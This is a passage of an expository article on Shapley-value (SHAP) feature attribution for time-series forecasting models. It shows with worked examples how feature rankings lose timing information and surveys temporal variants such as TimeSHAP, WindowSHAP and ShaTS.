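# Feature Attribution and Temporal Explanation in Sequential Forecasting Models

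## Forecasting windows, Shapley values and the SHAP ranking

Feature attribution explains a machine learning model's output by giving each input a score for its share in that output. In time-series forecasting, a model predicts future values of a quantity from past data, so its inputs also have dates. A flood model, for example, takes yesterday's rain and last month's rain as separate numbers. Someone who wants to know why the model predicts a flood may need to know which of them raised the forecast, and for which of the coming days. Temporal explanation methods try to answer this. The usual starting point is a simpler tool, the SHAP ranking, which lists a model's input variables in order of importance. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, which many temporal methods also use.

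### The input table and the forecast horizon

A forecaster is a model that predicts future values from a window of past ones. Its input is a table in which each column holds one input variable, or feature, such as rainfall, and each row holds one time step. The rows together form the input window. A row's lag is how many time steps before the forecast it falls, so the most recent row has lag 1. An input cell is one entry of the table, the value of one feature at one lag. The model outputs one number for each future time step it predicts. Each of these time steps is a forecast step, and together they form the forecast horizon.

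*RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) describes a river forecaster of this kind. Its main input is a table of 3,285 cells, which holds nine weather variables for each of the past 365 days. It also takes forecasts of six weather variables for the coming week and 84 numbers describing the catchment, the land that drains into the river. It predicts discharge, the volume of water the river carries per unit of time, for the current day and each of the next seven. Past discharge is not an input, so the model has to infer from the weather record alone how much water the catchment is holding.

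Other forecasters are smaller at one end or the other. The river model in *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) also takes in 365 days but returns a single number, the next day's streamflow. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, work with 24 hourly values of 14 weather variables, 336 cells in all, from which their models predict the temperature at each of the next 24 hours. (They number the hours from the oldest, the reverse of a lag.)

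### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value named after him in the early 1950s, as a way to divide what a group earns together. The setting is a game with a set D of players and a function v that gives the payoff v(S) of every subset S of the players, a subset being called a coalition. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the rise in payoff when the player joins it. The Shapley value of player i is the average of these contributions over all orders in which the players can join:

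$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, describes three men who earn money according to the best score any of them gets on a set of questions. One man gets five right, another four, and the last none, and the profit is $5. If the man with five joins before the man with four, he adds $5; if he joins afterwards, he adds $1. Each happens in half of the orders, so his Shapley value is $3. The man with four adds either $4 or nothing, which averages to $2, and the man with no right answers gets nothing. When Lundberg and Lee asked online workers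 to divide the money, their answers agreed with the Shapley division much better than with those of two rival methods. This is decent evidence that the rule matches intuition in a three-player game, but it has little bearing on whether people can make sense of several thousand scores at once.

The case for the Shapley value over other averages rests mainly on four axioms, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists as follows:

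- Dummy: a player who never changes any coalition's payoff gets zero. Formally, if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for all S, then φ_i = 0.
- Symmetry: two players who always make the same contribution get equal credit. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i or j, then φ_i = φ_j.
- Efficiency: the credits add up to the payoff of the full group, Σ φ_i = v(D). This assumes that the empty coalition earns nothing.
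- Linearity: if a payoff is a combination of two others, v = αu + βw, then its Shapley values are the same combination, φ_i(v) = αφ_i(u) + βφ_i(w).

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies all four axioms. How attractive that makes it depends on the game, and a forecasting model does not define one by itself.

### From the game to the forecast

To define such a game, an analyst has to choose the players, the payoff and what happens when a player is absent. In the standard construction, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is the model's output for one particular forecast. Inputs that are present keep their observed values, while absent inputs are set to a baseline, such as their average in the training data, because most models cannot run on incomplete input. The Shapley value of an input in this game is its SHAP value (short for "SHapley Additive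 exPlanations"). Under the efficiency axiom, as stated in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline.

Take an invented river forecaster with four input cells, small enough to work by hand:

forecast = 10 + 0.5 R1 + 0.2 R2 + 0.1 R3 − 0.3 T1

R1, R2 and R3 are the rainfall at lags 1 to 3, and T1 is the temperature at lag 1. Suppose R1, R2 and R3 are 10, 0 and 20, each with a baseline of 4, and T1 is 12, with a baseline of 10. The forecast is 10 + 5 + 0 + 2 − 3.6 = 13.4. With every input at its baseline, the forecast is 10 + 2 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 3 = 10.2.

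Switching R1 from its baseline of 4 to its observed value of 10 raises the forecast by 0.5 × 6 = 3. The increase is the same whether R1 joins before or after the other inputs, because the formula has no term in which two inputs act together. R1 therefore adds 3 in all 24 joining orders, so its Shapley value, the average over those orders, is also 3. The other three values can be calculated the same way. In any linear model, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its observed value and its baseline.

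| Input cell | Coefficient | Value | Baseline | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 3.0 |
| R2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | −0.8 |
| R3 | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 1.6 |
| T1 | −0.3 | 12 | 10 | −0.6 |

The four values sum to 3.2, the difference between 13.4 and 10.2. R2 gets a negative score even though no rain fell at that lag, because a dry day has less rain than the baseline day and so lowers the forecast.

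The scores therefore depend on the baseline as well as on the model. If every baseline is zero, the same forecast breaks down into 5, 0, 2 and −3.6, measured from a starting point of 10. The dry day now scores 0, and temperature goes from the weakest of the four inputs to the second strongest. (Lundberg and Lee's rule for linear models uses the model's constant term, here 10, as the starting point. That is correct for baselines of zero, but with average values as baselines the starting point is 10.2.) Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this dependence with a model that uses a person's sex as an input. With a baseline of zero, the feature scores 0 or −10 for the same person, depending only on whether the data code men as 0 or as 1. An average baseline avoids this problem but describes a person who is half male and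 half female. Chen and colleagues prefer to average over many baselines from real data. A separate dispute, serious for time series, is whether those replacement values should be consistent with the inputs that remain.

The order in which inputs join matters once they interact. Adding a term 0.01 × R1 × R3 to the river model crudely represents new rain running off faster over wet ground. The term equals 0.16 with both inputs at baseline, 0.4 with only R1 present, 0.8 with only R3 present, and 2 with both present. R1 adds 0.24 if it joins first and 1.2 if it joins after R3, for an average of 0.72. The same calculation gives R3 1.12, and the two shares sum to the term's full rise of 1.84. By linearity, these amounts add to the earlier ones, so R1's SHAP value becomes 3.72 and R3's becomes 2.72.

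Lundberg and Lee adapted the uniqueness result to models. They proved that, among explanations that assign each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers sum to the model's output (local accuracy), a missing input gets no credit (missingness), and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more (consistency). The theorem determines how to share the payoff only after the players, baseline and payoff have been chosen, and a good deal of the literature on time series is about those choices. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use the forecast's squared error as the main payoff instead of the forecast itself, so a positive score means that the input made the forecast more accurate.

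A model with several outputs has one game per output. RiverFormer outputs eight discharge values, so a complete explanation of its historical weather table would contain 8 × 3,285 = 26,280 SHAP values for a single river on a single day.

### Estimating SHAP values

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every coalition. With n players there are 2^n coalitions, or 2^336 for the small weather table of Zhao and colleagues. Practitioners therefore run the model on a random sample of coalitions and estimate the Shapley values from the results.

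KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed and which works for any model, turns the estimate into a regression problem. It draws a sample of coalitions and runs the model on each, with the missing inputs replaced. Then it fits an additive formula, a constant plus one coefficient for every input present, to the resulting outputs. The fit is by least squares, and each coalition S has the weight

$$W(S) = \frac{|D|-1}{\binom{|D|}{|S|}\,|S|\,(|D|-|S|)}$$

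With these weights, a fit to all coalitions gives the Shapley values as its coefficients, and a fit to a sample of coalitions approximates them. In the four-cell river example, coalitions of one or three inputs have weight 1/4 and coalitions of two have weight 1/8. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions count most because they show most clearly the effect of one input alone or of removing it. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to the right total.

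By default, the SHAP library runs the model on 2,048 coalitions plus two more for each input, which comes to 8,618 coalitions for the 3,285 weather cells of the large river model. Each missing value also needs a replacement from background data. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) describes the common approach of drawing the missing values several times and averaging the outputs, which multiplies the number of model runs. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP by default selects the top ten inputs and drops the rest. That may suit a model with a dozen features, but an analyst who wants a score for each of several thousand input cells has to change this setting.

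SHAP values can sometimes be computed without sampling. The SHAP library's exact routine works well for up to about 15 features, and the rule in the river example gives the values directly for linear models. For models built from decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Neural forecasters usually have no such shortcut, so their SHAP values contain sampling noise.

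### From single forecasts to a ranking

Everything so far explains one forecast. To summarise a model, an analyst computes SHAP values for many forecasts and puts them in a matrix with one row per forecast and one column per feature. SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP methods*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the usual formula for the importance of feature j over n forecasts:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

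I_j is the average absolute SHAP value of feature j. Sorting the features by I_j gives the SHAP ranking, which SHAP's *bar plot* function draws with one bar per feature.

A ranking of features needs one score per feature, but the river example has three for rain. As Zhao and colleagues note, most Shapley methods handle this by making each whole feature a single player, so all of its lags are added or left out together. In the linear model, switching in the three rain values at once raises the forecast by 3 − 0.8 + 1.6 = 3.8. The same model makes a second forecast during a hot dry spell, with rain of 0, 2 and 0 and a temperature of 20. Rain contributes −2 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −2.8 and temperature −3, which lowers the forecast from 10.2 to 4.4.

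| Feature | Wet spell | Hot dry spell | Average absolute value | Average with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3.8 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Temperature | −0.6 | −3.0 | 1.8 | −1.8 |

Over these two forecasts, rain ranks first, at 3.3 against 1.8. The last column shows why the ranking uses absolute values. Rain raises one forecast and lowers the other, so its signed values would mostly cancel. For a linear model whose baseline is the average over the same forecasts, every feature's signed average is exactly zero, however strongly the model depends on that feature.

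The overall ranking can differ from the ranking for a single forecast. In the table, rain ranks first overall, but temperature moved the forecast slightly more in the hot dry spell. The difference can be much larger with real data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues explained a model of mortality risk for 14,407 people with 79 features, and found that some features low in the overall ranking, including many medical test results, mattered a great deal for a few individuals. A feature that matters a little for everyone can have the same average as one that matters a lot for a few people, so they recommended plotting every person's SHAP value as a dot beside the bars. In flood forecasting, people care most about the rare cases, so an average over thousands of quiet days is a poor guide to the forecast before a flood.

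*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) sorts questions about a forecaster by scope, with examples from retail. A local question is about one forecast at one point in time, such as why the sales forecast for 1 July 2019 is so far above average. A semi-local question covers a stretch of the horizon, such as why sales over the next four weeks look high. A global question is about which attributes the model relies on most. A SHAP ranking answers the global question with one number per feature, which leaves out both the lag and the forecast step.

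## How a feature ranking loses the timing

A year of daily RiverFormer forecasts for one river produces about 9.6 million SHAP values for past weather alone. A SHAP ranking reduces these to nine entries, one per weather variable. Much of the lost information is about timing, and "when" can mean four different things.

### Four meanings of "when"

Suppose a storm crosses the catchment and the model predicts a flood. Someone might want to know about:

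- Lag: did yesterday's rain raise the forecast, or the rain of three weeks ago?
- Forecast step: did the rain raise the predicted discharge for tomorrow, for next week, or both?
- Date of the forecast: does temperature drive the forecasts made during the spring snowmelt but hardly matter to those made in autumn?
- Position of the event: what would the model have predicted if the same storm had come five days later?

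A full set of SHAP values, one for every combination of input cell, forecast step and date, shows how attribution varies with lag, step and date, but not how the forecast would change if an event moved to a different lag. The SHAP value of a storm at lag 8 compares inputs that contain the storm with inputs that have baseline rain in its place, and none of them has the storm at lag 3. To find out how a later storm would have changed the forecast, an analyst has to run the model on a new sequence with the storm moved.

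In *Multivariate longitudinal data for survival analysis of cardiovascular event prediction*, Nguyen, Vasconcellos and colleagues (2023) predicted heart disease and stroke from six medical exams that 3,539 young adults had over 15 years. Besides SHAP, they applied a method that shuffles a variable's values over time and records how the predictions change. For smoking and LDL cholesterol, early values mattered more than recent ones. For most variables, the order of the values also affected the predictions. A feature ranking with LDL cholesterol near the top would have shown neither finding, though both findings come from one model and a group with only 181 heart or stroke events.

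### From scores to a ranking

Let φ_{n,h}(i, ℓ) be the SHAP value of feature i at lag ℓ, for forecast n and forecast step h. One common way to turn these scores into a ranking is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Bigl|\sum_{\ell}\phi_{n,h}(i,\ell)\Bigr|$$

where N is the number of forecasts and H the number of forecast steps. Only the index i survives. Many analysts skip the inner sum by making each whole feature a single player, in which case scores for separate lags never exist.

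| Operation | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Making a whole feature one player | The lag, before any scoring |
| Summing over lags | The lag, and any effects that cancel between lags |
| Taking absolute values | Whether the input raised or lowered the forecast, and any switch between the two |
| Averaging over forecasts | The date of the forecast |
| Averaging over forecast steps | The step affected |

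Two invented forecasters show that a feature ranking can lose the lag completely. Each predicts one day ahead from a feature x and a single value z of another feature. All baselines are 0 in this and the later invented examples.

- One-day forecaster: x(lag 1) + 0.5z
- Seven-day forecaster: x(lag 7) + 0.5z

Both forecasters are linear, so a SHAP value is a coefficient times an observed value. The SHAP value of x is its value from yesterday in the one-day forecaster and its value from a week ago in the seven-day forecaster. Assume that the inputs are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour does not change with the date. The average size of x is then the same one day and seven days before each forecast. If x averages 4 in absolute value and z averages 2, x gets an average absolute score of 4 and z gets 1 in both models. The two bar charts are therefore identical, although a jump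 in x on Monday changes one model's forecast for Tuesday and the other's for the following Monday.

More data or better estimates would not distinguish the two models, because these scores are already exact. When each input cell (one feature at one lag) is a player, all of x's credit is at lag 1 in one model and at lag 7 in the other. Summing the credit over lags removes this difference.

### Absolute values before or after the sum

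Another forecaster responds to the latest change in x:

forecast = x(lag 1) − x(lag 2) + 0.5z

If x is 10 on both days and z is 6, the SHAP values are 10 for x at lag 1, −10 for x at lag 2 and 3 for z. Summing x's values and then taking the absolute value gives x a score of 0 and z a score of 3, so z ranks first. Taking absolute values and then summing gives x a score of 20, so x ranks first.

Both orders are valid. Since x did not change, its history as a whole produced the same forecast as the baseline would have, so 0 is a fair score for the whole history. But each reading of x moves the forecast by 10 on its own. If the sensor had failed yesterday and reported 0, the forecast would have been −7 instead of 3. An operator worried about faulty readings therefore needs the score of 20.

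Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, put both orders into one formula. Their models use four days of data to predict whether a 5G radio link will fail within the next day. A feature's importance for one prediction is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{\ell}\bigl((1-\alpha)\,\phi(i,\ell) + \alpha\,|\phi(i,\ell)|\bigr)$$

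with α = 0 for plain sums and α = 1 for sums of absolute values. They chose α = 0 because they explained only failures that the model had predicted correctly. That choice keeps an input's effects on failures from cancelling against its effects on working links. It does nothing about cancellation between lags, which reduced x to 0 above.

An analyst who averages attributions over many predictions must also choose whether to take absolute values before or after averaging. Taking them after lowers the scores of channels whose effect changes sign from case to case, while taking them before picks out the channels with the largest effects in either direction. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, ranked input channels both ways and kept only those that both rankings selected. Both rankings start from a signed average over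 time, so a channel whose positive and negative attributions cancel across time steps would score low in both.

Absolute values can also mix up helpful and harmful inputs. The accuracy-based scores of Zhao and colleagues give harmful inputs a negative sign. They ran a deletion test, which removes cells in order of claimed importance and measures how fast the forecasts deteriorate. Ranking cells by signed scores beat a simpler ranking, based on removing one cell at a time, in 26 of 27 runs, while ranking by the same scores without signs beat it in only 16. The signed ranking's advantage did not hold up when the test replaced deleted cells with values that were plausible given the remaining ones, so it depends partly on how deleted cells are replaced.

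### One player or several

For the forecaster that responds to changes, making x a single player would also give x a score of 0, the same as summing over lags first. That agreement fails once a model multiplies inputs together. Take

forecast = x(lag 1) × x(lag 2) × z

with all three values equal to 1. The forecast is 1 if all three inputs are present and 0 if any is missing, so the last input to join gets all the credit. With input cells as players, each of the three comes last in a third of the orders and scores 1/3, which gives x a total of 2/3. With features as players, x and z each come last in half of the orders and score 1/2. So x either counts twice as much as z or ties with it, for the same model and the same forecast.

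*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives the general rule that a payoff breaks down into separate effects and interactions, with each interaction credited equally to the players in it. Grouping lags changes the number of players. If the product contained seven lags of x and one value of another feature, x would get 7/8 of the credit with cells as players, but still half with features as players.

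In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved that the two calculations must agree when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of inputs, and the groups are statistically independent. With fixed baselines, as in these examples, the first condition is enough. Independence matters when the replacement for a missing input depends on the inputs that remain. Few neural forecasters are likely to have this additive form. Zhao and colleagues point out that summing cell scores over lags does not recover the feature-level game.

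Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing the cell scores. The sums are not proper Shapley values for the groups, and they take far more computation. Going from 50 features to 5 groups reduces the exact calculation by a factor of more than 10¹³. This is a good argument if one wants only the group totals. Someone who also needs the lags has to compute the cell scores anyway, and those scores need not add up to the bars of a feature-level chart.

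### Averages over dates and forecast steps

Averaging a feature's scores over forecasts can hide a seasonal pattern as easily as a few unusual cases. A feature that scores 6 in every winter forecast and 0 in every summer forecast ties with one that scores 3 all year. Similarly, when scores are averaged over two forecast steps, a feature that scores 4 at the first and 0 at the second ties with one that scores 2 at both.

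Studies of real models differ on how much feature importance shifts between dates. In *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit-risk prediction, the SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a rank correlation of 0.9959, where 1 means the same order. The five most important features were the same in both years, even though some inputs had drifted noticeably since training. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found larger shifts. In economic downturns, income and employment status gained influence and the credit score lost some. Its rank correlations between years ranged from 0.758 to 0.912, on a stricter scale than the one in *CredWise*, but the cosine similarity of the same importance scores never fell below 0.991. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the few largest scores, so the order of the rest can change without affecting it much.

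An average over all cases can also stay flat while the cases that matter change. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, tracked monthly SHAP importance in synthetic card data over 21 months and measured the change from month to month with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical importance profiles. The model scores single transactions rather than forecasting a series, but the same method can be applied to forecasting models.

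| Model | All transactions | Fraud cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first three months | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| Retrained every month | 0.037 | 0.074 |

With a fixed model, only the data can change the explanations, and they changed almost five times as much for fraud as for all transactions. Retraining increased the change in both groups. Some of the gap between the groups is probably noise, because each month had only 258 to 592 fraud cases and smaller samples gave larger distances. For all transactions, the distance was 0.017 with a monthly sample of 1,000 and 0.009 with 5,000. If the distance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which roughly fits Wu's numbers, a sample of 400 ordinary transactions would show about 0.027, around half the fraud figure.

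A stable ranking is also limited evidence that the relationships a model learned still hold. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) compares SHAP importance in two halves of a test period, finds the top input's average score almost identical, and treats this as strong evidence that the economic relationships behind the model still held. But the SHAP values of a fixed model depend only on the model and its inputs. If the link between those inputs and market troughs had broken halfway through, the same inputs would still have produced the same SHAP values. A rise in forecast errors would reveal the break.

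The supply-chain method in *DriftGuard* (2026) has a related problem. It subtracts a feature's average SHAP value in a normal period from its average in a period of poor forecasts, and treats the feature as a cause of the errors if the increase is large. But the payoff is the model's output, so an increase shows only that the feature now pushes the forecasts higher, which may be correct. A payoff based on forecast error, like the one Zhao and colleagues use, would be better for finding the causes of errors.

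### Features with many measurements

Summing absolute SHAP values favours features with many input cells. In hospital records, for example, a monitor may record heart rate every hour while the laboratory tests a patient's blood once a day. If twelve of the 24 heart-rate readings have a SHAP value of +1, the other twelve have −1, and the one blood test has 6, heart rate ranks first with a total of 24.

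| Method | Heart rate | Blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 24 | 6 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 | 6 |
| Average absolute value per measurement | 1 | 6 |

Heart rate ranks first only in the top row. Absolute values cannot cancel, so each additional reading can only add to the total. Sampling noise accumulates the same way. If a feature has no effect at any of 365 lags but its estimates are off by 0.01 on average, their absolute values sum to 3.65.

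In intensive care, some variables are normally measured more often than others. *Prediction of Acid-Base and Potassium Imbalances in Intensive Care Patients* sums SHAP values over time steps in records where vital signs and blood gases appear more often than other variables, so the number of measurements influences the totals.

Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, present a model that predicts whether an injured patient will die within 30 days and updates the prediction as new data arrive. For each series of vital signs, laboratory results or medications, they averaged the absolute SHAP values over the measured positions only, so gaps do not lower the score of a rarely measured series. One hour after first contact, the Glasgow Coma Scale, a rating of consciousness, scored highest among the continuous series, at 0.0484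 per measurement, followed by blood oxygen at 0.0240.

They also recovered some of the timing by recomputing the SHAP values at later points in the patients' stay, each time using only the data up to that point. Lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, mattered most between 6 and 24 hours. By 14 days, an injury severity score taken from the medical notes was the top continuous series. Each calculation included only patients still in hospital, so some of this shift may reflect who remained.

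Averaging per measurement has its own bias, toward signals with few observations. If all 24 heart-rate readings above had scored +1, heart rate would have moved the prediction by 24 and the blood test by 6, but the average would still put the blood test first. *GARLIC* (2026), which scores intensive-care measurements with a method based on a neural network's attention weights, reports that in four patients, signals with few observations got disproportionately high scores per observation, while the totals per signal differed little. Averages over few observations can also be erratic, and *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) adjusts its averages for entries that rarely occur.

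The choice also affects comparisons with inputs that have a single value. In the trauma study, age scored 0.171 at one hour and 0.465 at 14 days, and Millarch and colleagues concluded that fixed patient characteristics contributed most to the predictions. But age has all its credit in one cell, while the coma scale's score is an average per measurement, so comparing their scores does not show which input moved the predictions more.

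Frequent measurement can inflate a feature's score, but it can also make the feature more useful. *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality* averaged SHAP values over time steps, which removes the advantage of having more cells, and vital signs still outranked laboratory values. Models that used only laboratory values predicted deaths much less accurately. One possible reason, according to the study, is that in one of its databases each hourly value was the median of several readings and so fluctuated less.

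### What a ranking without timing is good for

SHAP scores each lag separately if each lag is a separate input. Papry and colleagues computed a SHAP value for every feature on every day before a predicted failure. In their examples, the link's downtime and error count jumped on the last day, at lag 1, and the scores for that day were high. The timing disappeared only when they summed the scores across days. In one of their heart-disease models, Nguyen and colleagues turned 32 variables from six exams into 192 separate inputs, so that each exam's value could receive its own score. Many studies publish both the separate and the summed scores. *A Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Acute Kidney Injury* plots SHAP values for each of four time points and then sums them to rank the variables independently of time.

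A feature ranking is the right answer to some questions, such as whether to remove a sensor. Removing a sensor removes all of its lags at once, which is what happens when a whole feature is treated as one player. Scores for single cells rely mostly on histories with scattered gaps, which removing the sensor would never produce.

Two studies tested rankings in this role by retraining models on fewer inputs. Papry and colleagues found that weather data contributed almost nothing to one of their failure predictors, a transformer network. Removing the weather and fixed site data reduced the network from 13,400 parameters to 5,800. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, improved by 4% in rural areas and 20% in cities. An older type of network relied on some weather inputs, so a sensor that ranks low for one model may still be useful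 to another. Serramazza and colleagues, who classify time series instead of forecasting them, cut 80–90% of the data and kept accuracy close to that of models trained on all of it. They computed the ranking with a fast model, and it also worked for slower, more accurate ones.

García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, argue that the total contribution of interest rates is often more meaningful to economists than the contribution of the interest rate five periods ago. Scoring every lag separately splits one economic influence into many small pieces and requires much more computation. Combining all lags of a variable into one feature avoids both problems. In forecasts of stock-market volatility, combining lags also gave consistent rankings across world regions.

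The lag matters again if the sensor question changes slightly. Suppose the operator of the one-day and seven-day forecasters can pay less for data on x that arrive three days late. The ranking gives x a score of 4 in both models, but with the late data the one-day forecaster would lose its most important input, while the seven-day forecaster would work exactly as before.

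## Shapley values for time steps, windows and single past values

The operator with late data can split x into two players, lags 1 to 3 and the older lags, and keep z as a third, rather than score every lag. Three players form only eight coalitions, so no sampling is necessary. In the one-day forecaster, the recent block of x scores 4 on average and the older block 0. In the seven-day forecaster, the recent block scores 0 and the older block 4. The delay would therefore hurt the one-day forecaster.

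Most temporal versions of SHAP keep the Shapley formula and change the players. Grouping more values into each player reduces the computation, but a player's single score does not show which times within it mattered. The table shows the options for the weather data of Zhao and colleagues, with 24 hourly values of 14 variables.

| One player is | Number of players | Number of coalitions | What a score can locate |
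|---|---|---|---|
| A variable over all 24 hours | 14 | 16,384 | The variable |
| An hour, with all variables | 24 | 16.8 million | The hour |
| A four-hour window, with all variables | 6 | 64 | The window |
| A variable in a four-hour window | 84 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | The variable and the window |
| An input cell | 336 | about 10¹⁰¹ | The variable and the hour |

### Time steps as players

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) explains a fraud detector that reads a bank customer's history of logins, payments and changes to account settings. The detector is a recurrent network, which processes events in order and carries a summary of the past from each event to the next. If an analyst applies KernelSHAP to the latest event only, that event receives all the attribution, because the summary of earlier events stays fixed. TimeSHAP instead alters the whole sequence, running KernelSHAP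 once with features as players and once with events as players. An absent event has all its features set to their training averages.

The sequences were long, with a median of about 139 events. A sample of 32,000 coalitions is a vanishing fraction of 2¹³⁹, so TimeSHAP first merges the distant past into one player:

1. Split the sequence into an older block and a recent block, starting with only the last event in the recent block.
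2. Treat the two blocks as the only players and compute their exact Shapley values, which takes four coalitions.
3. If the older block's score is below a tolerance, keep it as a single player and stop. Otherwise move the split back by one event and repeat.

The computation this search needs grows linearly with the number of events. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median sequence shrank to 14 players, and the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the scores relative to their mean fell from 1.71 to 0.98. That is still a lot of noise, although scores near zero inflate this ratio.

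The rule tests the older block's total, so it can miss events whose effects cancel. If one old event raises the fraud score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, both can disappear into the merged player.

For the model's positive predictions, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average and earlier events for 59%, but individual cases varied widely. In one sequence of 286 events with a fraud score of 0.84, the current transaction contributed 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and several transactions followed that change, a pattern that fraud analysts associate with stolen accounts. The feature scores also raised a suspicion about the customer's age, and a later audit found that the detector produced more false alarms for older customers. The age finding has stronger support than the timing finding because the audit used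 separate data, while the timing was checked only against the analysts' sense of what fraud looks like.

For short sequences, Shapley values can be computed exactly, without sampling. *T-MoXAI* (Inha, Vali and colleagues, 2026) treats each clinic visit in a course of fertility treatment as a player. It computes exact values for up to five visits and samples coalitions beyond that, replacing each missing visit with a placeholder that the network learned in training. Hiding the three highest-scoring visits lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks successes above failures, by 0.042, against 0.027 for three random visits. The full model's AUC was only 0.660, and guessing gives 0.5, so there was not much performance to lose. The difference was much clearer in the same test on wheat-yield forecasts, where hiding the top three dates raised the squared error by 0.112, against 0.018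 for random dates.

A score for a time step covers all variables at once. One might hope to fill the gap by computing feature scores separately and reading the two lists together, but the lists do not determine which feature mattered when. Take two invented forecasters:

- Forecaster A: x(lag 1) + z(lag 7)
- Forecaster B: x(lag 7) + z(lag 1)

If all values are 1, then x and z each score 1 in both models, and so do lag 1 and lag 7. The scores are identical even though each model uses for x the lag that the other uses for z.

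TimeSHAP avoids this with a third calculation. It takes the features and events whose scores exceed a threshold, treats each cell where they cross as a separate player, and combines the remaining cells into a few groups. In Bento and colleagues' illustration, a table of 60 events and 10 features has two relevant events and three relevant features, which gives 13 players instead of 600. This works as long as the important cells lie in rows and columns that score highly as a whole. A cell may not get its own score if the rest of its row cancels its effect.

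### Windows and blocks of lags

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) groups neighbouring time steps into windows and treats each window as a player. For series of 120 hourly steps, merging ten adjacent steps cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. A variant, Dynamic WindowSHAP, uses narrow windows around important moments and wide ones elsewhere. García-García and colleagues suggest that in a model that predicts government default, windows could separate a year of gradual decline from a shock in the last week.

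Evaluations and heat maps usually need a score for each time step, so analysts spread a window's score back over its steps. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which compares eight ways of segmenting a series, divides each segment's score by its length so that the steps still add up to the segment's score. The resulting step scores look more precise than they are. Suppose lags 5 to 8 of x form one window in the seven-day forecaster, and the window scores 4. Each lag then gets a score of 1, although the model uses lag 7 and ignores the other three. A forecaster that averaged the four lags could produce the same scores. If a storm straddles a window boundary, its credit is split between two windows, and neither may stand out.

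*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) lets the analyst group inputs by time step, by sensor over the whole window, or by set of related sensors, and treats each group as a player. It forms the groups before computing any Shapley values, so the values in a group always enter or leave a coalition together. It fills in absent groups with values from real windows in a background sample.

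Their test case is a small working water-treatment plant on which researchers staged 36 cyberattacks. The detector reads ten seconds of data from 44 sensors and actuators. Some devices have several input columns because a valve's state is encoded as a set of yes-or-no columns. The full table has 690 cells. Grouping them gives 10 players by second, 44 by device or 6 by plant process. An exact calculation needs 1,024 coalitions for the seconds and 64 for the processes, while the devices require sampling. Six process scores are more useful than 690 cell scores to an operator deciding which part of the plant to inspect. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS found the critical moments and affected devices and used fewer resources than standard SHAP. The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data, and the other seven raised no alarm to explain.

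A block of lags can also span the whole input window. Choi, Shin and Shin (2025), in *Vector SHAP Values for Machine Learning Time Series Forecasting*, treat all lags of a variable as one player, which is the feature-level game again and gives no information about timing. They forecast the volatility of South Korea's stock market from that of markets in 16 countries. When they merged a region's countries into one player, its score was very close to the sum of the countries' scores. Interactions can make the two differ, as the product example showed, so the countries probably interacted little in this model.

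### Groups of variables over segments

Fixed windows ignore what happens in the data. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, derive the players from the data in three steps:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of variables depends on each other in the training data, including nonlinear dependence, and cluster the variables into groups.
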